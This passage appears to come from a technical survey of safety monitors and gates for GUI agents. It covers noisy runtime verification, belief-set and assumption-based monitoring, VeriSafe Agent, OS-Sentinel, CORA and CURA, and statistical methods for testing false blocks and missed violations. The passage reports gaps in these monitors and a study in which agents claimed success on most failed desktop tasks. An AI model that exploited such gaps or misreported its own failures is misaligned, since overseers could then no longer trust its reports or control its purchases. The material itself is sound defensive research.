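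A trace can also be wrong for reasons other than misreading. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model four kinds of noise, in which a position is lost, corrupted, repeated or out of order. One of their examples is a Mars rover whose messages arrive in the wrong sequence. They ask which rules are immune to each kind of noise, and for which rules a verdict reached over a noisy channel is trustworthy. Under rule 2, losing the position with a good summary causes a false block at worst, but losing a change to the order may let the agent buy at the wrong price. The gate handles every action the agent takes, so it shouldn't lose an edit by the agent, but it can lose a change that the shop makes between two screenshots.

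### Keeping several possibilities open

A monitor can keep a set of every state that fits what it has observed, rather than guess a missing fact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, a 2022 paper on gates of this kind for learning agents, calls this set a belief support. After each action, the monitor works out every state the action could have led to from any state in the set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It needs to know which changes are possible, but not how likely they are.

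Suppose the agent clicks the unnamed icon that may raise the quantity. The set now contains two situations, one with one kettle in the basket and one with two. The gate allows an order only if it would be right in both, so it blocks the order. When the basket page shows "Quantity: 1", the monitor removes the two-kettle situation and the gate can allow the order.

Unlike Kleene's three values, this method preserves connections between facts. Suppose the order has either free delivery and a total of £36, or express delivery and a total of £43. "The delivery is express" and *tot* are both unknown, so Kleene's rules make "the delivery is express or *tot*" unknown too. A monitor that checks both situations finds that the statement is true in each.

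*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that stores formulas about the unknown values instead of listing every situation. If the delivery charge d is blurred, the monitor can record the total as 36 + d and finish the calculation once d is known. In general the stored formulas keep growing, but for some kinds of data, including true-or-false values and linear arithmetic, the monitor can prune them to a constant size without losing any conclusions.

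A monitor also needs verdicts for what it can't determine. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) adds such verdicts. In its case study, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain. The monitor then groups the two and gives the group a value only when both members have the same one. Besides true and false, it can report that a rule is undecided, that it can no longer find the rule violated, that it can no longer find it satisfied, or that it will never be able to decide. The last verdict would be useful to a gate, because it means that waiting won't help and the gate should ask the user.

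Ferrando and Malvone prove that when a monitor with a limited view reports true or false, a monitor with a full view would report the same. The proof assumes that every fact the monitor receives is correct, so it covers missing information but not errors such as the labeller reading £43 as £13.

A gate needs probabilities to handle misreadings. If any reading may be wrong, a total of £43 is always possible, so a gate that required every possible situation to be safe would block every order. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, find that tracking only which states are possible, without their probabilities, can be too cautious to use. They use labelled examples to estimate how often the perception system makes each error, and calculate a range for each rate. Their gate allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability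 for all error rates within these ranges.

The range of plausible error rates can be wide. If a labeller misjudges the total on 2 of 100 test pages, the method they use gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7.0%. Suppose one in ten summaries is over the limit. If the labeller classifies a total as acceptable after a single reading, the chance that it is acceptable is 99.8% at an error rate of 2%, but 99.2% at 7%. A gate that requires 99.5% would allow the order based on the 2% estimate, but block it if the requirement had to hold across the whole interval.

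Scarbro and Mangal tested their method on four simulated control problems, including an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a runway. The method was safer than earlier ones, but the version with a guarantee could not handle the largest models. It also assumes exact knowledge of how the system responds to each action, which is realistic for a simulated aircraft but not for an unfamiliar online shop. Error rates can also change, for instance when the shop adopts a new typeface, and the guarantee then holds only if the new rates are still within the range.

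### Assumptions about the shop

A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has a model of how the shop works. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) builds monitors from a rule and a model of the system. The monitor reaches a verdict when the executions of the model that fit the observations either all satisfy the rule or all violate it.

In Tian's example, bottles move along a factory line and receive one ingredient at each of two stations. A hidden fault can stop a station from filling a bottle. The model contains little beyond the rule that bottles and ingredients don't appear or vanish by themselves. That is enough for the monitor to infer the fault from an unfilled bottle and to predict, before the bottle reaches the final check, that it will fail.

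For the kettle, suppose the payment page doesn't show the total. The kettle costs £36, and the author of the rules knows that this shop delivers either free in five days or the next day for £7. The monitor can then decide whether the total is at most £40 from the delivery date:

| The payment page shows | Situations that fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Arrives in 5 days" | Free delivery, £36 | True, given the assumptions |
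| "Arrives tomorrow" | Express delivery, £43 | False, given the assumptions |
| No date | Both | Inconclusive |
| "Arrives in 5 days" and a total of £43 | None | Out of model |

The last verdict is the most useful one for a website that may change without notice. It means the shop has done something the assumptions rule out, so the monitor should stop relying on them. Writing "if the assumptions hold, then the total is at most £40" as an ordinary formula would lose this warning, because the formula is true whenever the assumptions fail.

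However, the warning comes only if the contradiction is visible. If the shop starts charging £5 for delivery that used to be free, and the payment page still shows only "Arrives in 5 days", the monitor will wrongly conclude that the total is £36. For a payment, it seems safer to use assumptions to block an order or to decide where the agent should look next, and to require a displayed total before allowing the order.

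Assumptions can also describe time. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) handles observations whose timing is uncertain. If a screenshot 28 seconds after the order shows no receipt and one at 33 seconds does, the monitor can't tell whether the shop met a 30-second limit. If the monitor could assume that this shop's receipts always arrive within ten seconds or not at all, it could settle the question at 28 seconds, because a missing receipt would already mean that something had gone wrong.

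Drawing these extra conclusions takes more computation. Tian proves that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, and undecidable for some systems with infinitely many states. A model with a few delivery options and quantities is small enough that this doesn't matter. Writing an accurate model for each shop is likely to be the bigger difficulty.

### What other channels add

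The other remedy is to let the monitor observe more. An extra channel helps if it distinguishes two situations that look the same on the screen, but each channel also requires trust in whoever supplies it.

| Channel | What it can add | Whom or what one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | Content out of view, hidden form fields, the destination a form names | The site's scripts, the browser and its extensions |
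| Accessibility tree | Keyboard focus, ticked boxes, selected options | The developer's labels and the operating system |
| Network requests | The real destination and contents of a request before it leaves | The program that intercepts the request, and one's own reading of its format |
| Declared state | The account in use, the exact total, the effect of each control | The app's developer |

The DOM helps most with content that is out of view. It would show the ticked box for a monthly plan without any scrolling. It can also show elements inserted into a page, a kind of change that the pixel re-check in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* missed. The DOM can show a form's default destination, but a script can send the card number somewhere else when the user presses the button. Predicting that would require analyzing the script.

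The **accessibility tree** describes controls as they are now, but it has little to say about what happens once the order leaves the browser.

Network requests provide evidence of what a click will do. A program inside the browser could hold the request that the order click produces, check its destination, quantity and address, and then release it. This gives the gate a second check after the click, when it no longer has to predict the effect of an unnamed button. But many requests contain only an identifier for the basket, and the shop's server looks up the rest. The program also sees card numbers and passwords, so a fault in it could do more harm than a bad purchase. Some apps refuse to connect through such a program.

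Declared state could answer the question about the account directly, but it relies on the shop to declare that state correctly. If a developer adds a delivery option and forgets to update the declaration, the monitor receives an exact but wrong total.

None of these channels shows what the shop's server will do. If the server displays and declares £36 but charges £43, the monitor can't distinguish this from an honest sale until the charge appears. The user could enforce the limit on the charge itself by paying with a card capped at £40. They would then have to trust the bank, but not the shop or the labeller.

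More access also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Chen and colleagues compared four programs that review an agent's work after it has finished. ZeroGUI gets only the screenshots. IRA, VAGEN and the team's own system, SCOUT, can also inspect files and settings. SCOUT begins by writing a list of risks specific to the task. All four ran on GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Reviewer | F1 for completed tasks | F1 for unsafe runs |
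|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| IRA | 68.6% | 38.9% |
| VAGEN | 68.7% | 29.4% |
| SCOUT | 74.5% | 75.4% |

Access to the computer helped IRA and VAGEN judge whether the agent had finished the task, but they were much worse than ZeroGUI at recognising unsafe behaviour. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because both were designed to check completion and each reviewer with access judged a fresh set of runs. Still, when Chen and colleagues removed the step that writes the list, SCOUT's score for unsafe runs fell from 75.4% to 53.1%, so a reviewer apparently needs to know what to look for. A monitor with fixed rules has such a list from the start, but it can only check for what is on it.

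*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) reports a failure in which a reviewer had to decide whether a video was playing full-screen. The reviewer saw playback controls in the screenshot and concluded that the video was in a window. It never checked the window's size, which would have given the answer.

A monitor that reads saved data exactly may still lack the correct values to compare it with. The StateAct agent of Yang and colleagues has a final check that reads the saved files and databases directly. It caught a calendar import that had saved only 8 of 14 events, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect tasks that reached it, mostly because it lacked the correct values. The kettle monitor gets the limit and the address from the user, but it would have the same problem with an instruction such as "buy a good kettle".

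### The case for pixels

Pixels are useful despite these limits, mainly because they are always available, whereas every other channel is missing for some applications. A monitor can read the screen of any application that a GUI agent can operate from screenshots, including old desktop programs, remote desktops and apps whose developers don't know the monitor exists.

Some facts exist only on the screen, such as whether a chart is readable or a logo is in the right place. Yang and colleagues accept that direct access to the data gives no advantage there. In their results on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit when it worked from screenshots, 45.9% when it could use only code, and 61.6% when it had both. These scores measure agents rather than monitors, but they suggest that neither source can replace the other. Screenshots also preserve evidence that later disappears.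 SCOUT keeps them because a form may vanish from the page as soon as the agent submits it.

For a purchase, the main reason to read the pixels is that they show what the user would have seen. A page's DOM can contain a total of £36 in an element that never appears, while the page displays £43. A monitor that read only the DOM might accept the £36. When the DOM and the pixels disagree about the total, the gate should show the user the screenshot.

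## Testing a monitor, and what existing systems have scored

No published system appears to check a GUI agent's clicks against temporal-logic rules about rendered screens, so there are no test results for the whole monitor. Li and colleagues' VIGIL uses temporal logic but checks tool calls instead of clicks. The most similar system for graphical interfaces is VeriSafe Agent, which checks an agent's taps on a phone before they take effect. It uses a simpler logic and gets its facts from the app's developer, so it doesn't have to read pixels. Most of the later guards described below rely on models or statistics instead.

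### VeriSafe Agent

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, use a language model to translate each instruction into Horn clauses before the agent starts. A Horn clause is a rule of the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o

Each p is a condition, and o is an objective that the agent may achieve only when every condition holds. The kettle instruction might become two rules:

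OrderSummary(total ≤ 40, address = home) → Order

Order ∧ OrderResult(success = true) → Done

"Order" is the objective of the first rule and a condition of the second, so the agent must place a correct order before it can finish. The language has no other way to express the sequence of events. It has no "since" operator, and to forbid a second purchase the developer would have to declare a variable that counts orders.

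If the app has not yet shown a value, every condition on that value is false. Horn clauses only require conditions to be true, so with them a missing value can block an action but can't permit one. The kettle rules, however, require *edit* to be false.

The app's developer declares variables such as the total and attaches a short function to each important control. When a tap arrives, the function reports what the tap is about to change, and the control's normal code runs only if the check succeeds. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes five to ten lines of code for each declared state. The function tells the gate what a button will do, which is the hardest fact to read from pixels. The gate can also work without the "since" operator, provided the developer has covered every control that changes the total.

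A condition can be false even when the agent has made no mistake. An agent buying three apples may add them one at a time, so the condition on the basket is false until it adds the third. When an action makes a condition false, VeriSafe Agent sends soft feedback, a warning that the agent can override by repeating the action. Before an action that the agent has marked as critical, VeriSafe Agent checks the whole rule. If any condition fails, it blocks the action, even if the agent repeats it, and sends hard feedback listing what is missing. The agent also gets a "roadmap" that lists the conditions for each objective and marks those already met.

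### What its scores rest on

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent with GPT-4o on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps. Half of the instructions came with a recorded sequence of actions that carried them out correctly. For the other half, the team kept the recordings but changed a detail of each instruction, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so that the actions no longer matched.

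The best version judged 98.33% of the instructions correctly. With 150 instructions of each kind, it raised four false alarms (2.7%) and missed one error (0.7%). This version started with a stored list of conditions suited to the instruction, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to build such a list. Without the list, accuracy was 94.3%, which is probably a better guide to accuracy on an unfamiliar app.

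The feedback also helped the agent finish its work. On 25 hard tasks, the agent M3A completed 10 alone, 19 with VeriSafe Agent, and 23 when VeriSafe Agent also had the stored list. Having GPT-4o review each action, either before or after it was taken, fixed none of the 15 failures. In one task, M3A kept switching an upvote on and off until the roadmap showed that this condition was already met. Some of the improvement therefore comes from guidance, and a gate that only blocked actions might achieve less.

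These results are good, but they did not test the labeller. The apps were commercial products without public source code, so Lee and colleagues annotated the screens by hand with the values and changes that a developer would have declared. The scores therefore measure how well GPT-4o translated the instructions and how well the logic worked when given correct facts. A monitor that reads pixels would also misread some screens, and these errors accumulate over a long task.

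The altered instructions also produce a narrow range of errors, such as a wrong book list or a wrong time. They don't test whether the system notices a banner over a button, a price that rises after the agent has read it, or a second click on a slow page. Each instruction gets one verdict for the whole sequence, so the score can't be used to calculate a per-action false-block rate. Sequences averaged 5.67 steps in the simpler set and 19.16 in the harder one.

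A more serious weakness is that the agent itself decides which actions are critical. If it mistakes "Place order" for a button that leads to another page, it won't set the flag, and the most it can get is a warning that it may override. Agents are poor at recognising their own mistakes. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), 64 of 71 failed desktop tasks ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it reporting failure. A gate should determine whether an action is critical without relying on the agent, as the kettle monitor does by checking which button is under the click.

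VeriSafe Agent also compares text by meaning, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". It uses a language model to convert both strings into lists of numbers and treats the strings as equal if their similarity is at least 0.7. This helps with dates, but "14 Mill Lane" and "41 Mill Lane" would probably also match.

### Guards that rely on a model's judgement

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OS-Sentinel* that fixed rules like those of VeriSafe Agent are hard to scale and lack the context to tell a harmless action from a harmful one. Their system combines a vision-language model with fixed checks, which they call a formal verifier although the checks contain no temporal logic. One check computes a fingerprint of data about the phone's system files at each step and raises an alarm if the fingerprint changes. Two others search the screen for sensitive words and for patterns such as card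 numbers. The model separately judges the screenshots and actions, and in the standard setting an alarm from either part is enough. None of the fixed checks compares a price with a limit, so they would react the same way to a £36 checkout page and a £43 one.

Sun and colleagues' MobileRisk benchmark contains 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of the runs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the same model alone and 54.5% for older rule-based checks. Its F1 score of 73.0% implies that it caught roughly 78 of the 102 unsafe runs and raised false alarms on about 34 of the safe ones.

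A gate has to stop the first unsafe action, and OS-Sentinel was much worse at finding it. The score for this task gives full marks for naming the exact step, partial credit for a step one or two away, and full marks for raising no alarm on a safe run. OS-Sentinel scored 31.4 out of 100, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50, because half of the runs are safe.

TaskVM, the prototype that Yang and colleagues describe in *Task-State Governance*, uses a model as a verifier for a narrower check. The verifier looks at a fresh view of the screen to see whether the requested and protected values are right, and does so only when the agent reports that it has finished. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took 2.2 times as long. The verifier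 and the agent both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may make the same mistakes.

TaskVM had a clearer advantage at undoing changes. It restored an earlier state in 4 of the 6 cases that required it, while the two comparison agents had no command for this and succeeded in none of their 8. But TaskVM classes a completed payment as irreversible. If the agent had ordered a £43 kettle, the verifier could withhold the complete status from the task, but TaskVM could not undo the payment.

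*Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that also uses evidence from the device itself. The agent records the accessibility tree at each action and any changes in pixels and text around the target. It uses the results of its checks to decide whether to take the next step quickly or reason about it first. A labeller that stores what each of a shop's buttons did last time could use the same evidence.

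### Statistical guarantees

A model's judgement comes with no promise about how often it will be wrong. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, try to supply one. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the gate sends the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, CORA takes n earlier actions already labelled harmful or harmless and counts the harmful ones that a given threshold would have let through. If this count is k, CORA chooses the highest threshold for which

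(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the user's risk budget. In one of the paper's tests, n is 1,075 and α is 5%, so the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful actions. The method, called conformal risk control, then guarantees that on average no more than 5% of new actions are both harmful and executed. It assumes that the new actions are statistically like the labelled ones, which may fail when an app changes or when one action depends on the last. CORA can give more weight to labelled actions from the apps in use, which helps with the first problem.

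The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the percentage is of all proposed actions. Suppose buying a kettle takes 25 actions, one of which places the order, and the agent gets every order wrong. Then 4% of its actions are harmful, so a gate that let everything through would meet a 5% limit. To limit wrong payments, the developer would have to calibrate the threshold on order clicks alone.

On 150 harmful tasks, the harm rate was 4.37% with CORA and 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without a guard, so AutoGLM alone would also have met a 5% budget. Feng and colleagues put more weight on whether the guard intervenes at the right times. By that measure, CORA had an F1 score of 85.29%, compared with 39.56% for AutoGLM. On harmless tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily in 0.42% of cases.

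CORA did worse on MobileRisk. It caught 78 of the 102 unsafe runs, about as many as OS-Sentinel, but raised false alarms on 55 of the 102 safe ones. The paper also reports an F1 score of 66.38% for CORA and 19.05% for a model that reviews each action. This comparison is doubtful because Feng and colleagues probably scored the two systems on different sets of runs. The reviewing model's percentages fit a set of 130 runs with only 7 unsafe ones.

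CURA limits false alarms instead of harm. At each step it combines several signals into one number S, which is higher when the run looks less like a successful one. The signals include the length of the agent's output, changes on the screen and phrases such as "going in circles". CURA then updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

A single odd step affects W only briefly, but several in a row add up, and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues used exact binomial tests on successful runs to set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will trigger the alarm. When they chose 10%, 6.6% of successful runs triggered it, and CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. Handing the suspicious runs to a stronger model recovered 23 of 70 failures.

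The certificate doesn't cover failures that CURA misses. "Failure" here means an unfinished or faulty task, whether or not it did any harm. Kumar and colleagues also report that the method is weak on failures that happen quickly and without visible trouble.

The systems differ in when they can intervene, what they guarantee and which wrong purchases they might still let through:

| System | When it acts | What is guaranteed | A wrong purchase it could allow |
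|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSafe Agent | Before a tap | The verdict follows from the rule, if the translation and the declared facts are right | The agent doesn't mark the order as critical |
| OS-Sentinel | At each step, or after the run | A change in the file data it records raises an alarm | The model judge overlooks a £43 total |
| CORA | Before an action | A limit on average executed harm, as a share of all proposed actions | The order gets a low risk score |
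| CURA | During the run | A limit on the share of successful runs with a false alarm | The agent buys the wrong kettle quickly and confidently |
| TaskVM | Before it marks the task as complete | No statistical limit; a model checks the visible values | Any wrong order, which it can only detect afterwards |

### A test for the kettle monitor

The logic is the easiest part of the monitor to test. For the three kettle rules, the monitor stores two bits, *s* and *done*, and reads five propositions. If every proposition is true or false, there are 2² × 2⁵ = 128 possible steps. A short program can try all of them and compare each result with a slow, direct evaluation of the formulas. Allowing unknown values adds cases, but the program can still try them all. This comparison shows whether the monitor implements the formulas correctly, but checking that the formulas match what the user wants still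 takes example traces.

To test the labeller, people write down the correct value of every proposition for several hundred screenshot-action pairs, without seeing the labeller's answers. Two people should label some of the pairs independently. When Sun and colleagues had two annotators label a fifth of the MobileRisk runs as safe or unsafe, their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People should agree more often about a displayed total than about safety in general. If they don't, the proposition needs a clearer definition.

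Each proposition needs its own score, with wrong "true", wrong "false" and unknown answers counted separately. The screenshots should come from shops that the developer didn't use while adjusting the labeller, or the test will overstate how well the labeller reads a new shop.

The third test runs the whole gate on a copy of an online shop, where no real money is spent. The test program can read the true state of the basket, but the monitor must receive only the input it would have in real use. In Yang and colleagues' setup, only the test program can read or reset the application's internal data.

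Harmless tasks measure false blocks, and planted violations measure misses. It helps to give each violation a harmless twin that looks much the same. A quarter of the MobileRisk runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones, which shows whether a detector reacts to the violation or merely to the kind of task. For the kettle, the pairs could include:

| Rule | Planted violation | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
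| 1 | A cookie banner covers the order button | The banner appears next to the button |
| 2 | Express delivery raises the total to £43 | Express delivery raises it to £39, and the agent reads the new summary |
| 2 | The page shows 41 Mill Lane | The page shows 14 Mill Lane in capitals |
| 2 | The order costs £43, and an advert shows "Total £36" | The order costs £36, and an advert shows "Total £43" |
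| 3 | The page freezes after an order, and the agent clicks again | The gate blocked the first click, so the second is the first to reach the shop |

A capable agent may never attempt some of these violations, so a script should propose the forbidden clicks. Ray's experiments showed that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so a second series of tests should use a live agent on ordinary tasks.

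When the gate makes a wrong decision, the tester can replay the recorded trace with hand-written values for the propositions. If the decision is now right, the labeller was at fault; otherwise the fault is in the rule or the monitor. VeriSafe Agent's published scores correspond only to the replay with hand-written values. The recording should also include the times of the last snapshot and the click, to identify cases where the page changed after the labeller read it correctly.

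Two rates summarise the decisions:

false-block rate = harmless actions blocked / harmless actions proposed

missed-violation rate = violations allowed / violations attempted

An alarm after the payment counts as a miss, even if it comes only one step later. The tester should separately report how often the gate asks the user a question, since a gate that asked about every click would miss nothing but would be useless. The tester should also report the typical delay and the slowest 5%, with order clicks listed apart from other actions because the gate reads the screen again before them. Comparing the share of tasks completed with and without the gate shows how much it hinders the user.

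Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates because violations are rare in real use. Suppose one task in 50 contains a violation and a gate has VeriSafe Agent's best error rates. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 26 false ones. More than half of its alarms would be wrong, even though VeriSafe Agent's accuracy was 98.33% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong instructions. Precision also depends on how common violations are, so A11yLTLNav's 88.7% of correct reports can't be assumed for a gate that mostly checks harmless clicks.

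### From one action to a whole task

A small error rate per action can interrupt many tasks. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task of 20 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

| False blocks per action | Tasks of 20 actions interrupted | Tasks of 50 actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% |
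| 0.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

These figures change if the errors cluster in particular shops. With an average false-block rate of 1% and 20 actions per task, the share of interrupted tasks can range from 1%, if every action in the affected tasks is falsely blocked, to 20%, if no task has more than one false block. A tester should therefore count interrupted tasks directly as well as blocked actions.

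The kettle rules interrupt fewer purchases than this calculation suggests because they can block only order clicks. In a purchase with 20 actions, one of which is the order click, a 1% false-block rate on order clicks interrupts about 1% of purchases. The 18% applies to a guard that may block any action, such as a model that scores every step. It also applies to a rule against saving the card if the labeller often mislabels what a click does.

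### How many trials are enough

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
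| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 30 harmless trials of the re-check in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* belong in the first row. For more than about 30 trials, 3/n approximates the limit well. Any error raises the limit. With one missed error in 150, VeriSafe Agent's true miss rate on instructions of the same kind could be as high as 3.1%, and with four false alarms in 150, its false-positive rate could be as high as 6.0%.

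Even after a guard that can stop any action has allowed 300 harmless actions without a false block, its false-block rate could still be 1.0% per action, which would interrupt 18% of 20-action tasks. To show that the guard interrupts at most 5% of these tasks, a tester would have to rule out rates above 0.26% per action, which takes about 1,170 harmless actions in a row without a false block. Counting whole tasks is simpler and doesn't require the actions within a task to be independent. After 59 tasks without an interruption, the highest plausible share of interrupted tasks is just under 5%.

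Each kind of planted violation needs its own trials, since 300 covered buttons provide no evidence about repeated orders. If a script generates 300 variants of a page, they may not count as 300 trials. If a shop's layout largely determines whether the labeller succeeds, ten variants from each of 30 shops are closer to 30 trials, and the limit is nearer to 9.5% than to 1.0%. After retraining the labeller, the developer has to repeat the labeller and gate tests, but the results for the logic still hold.
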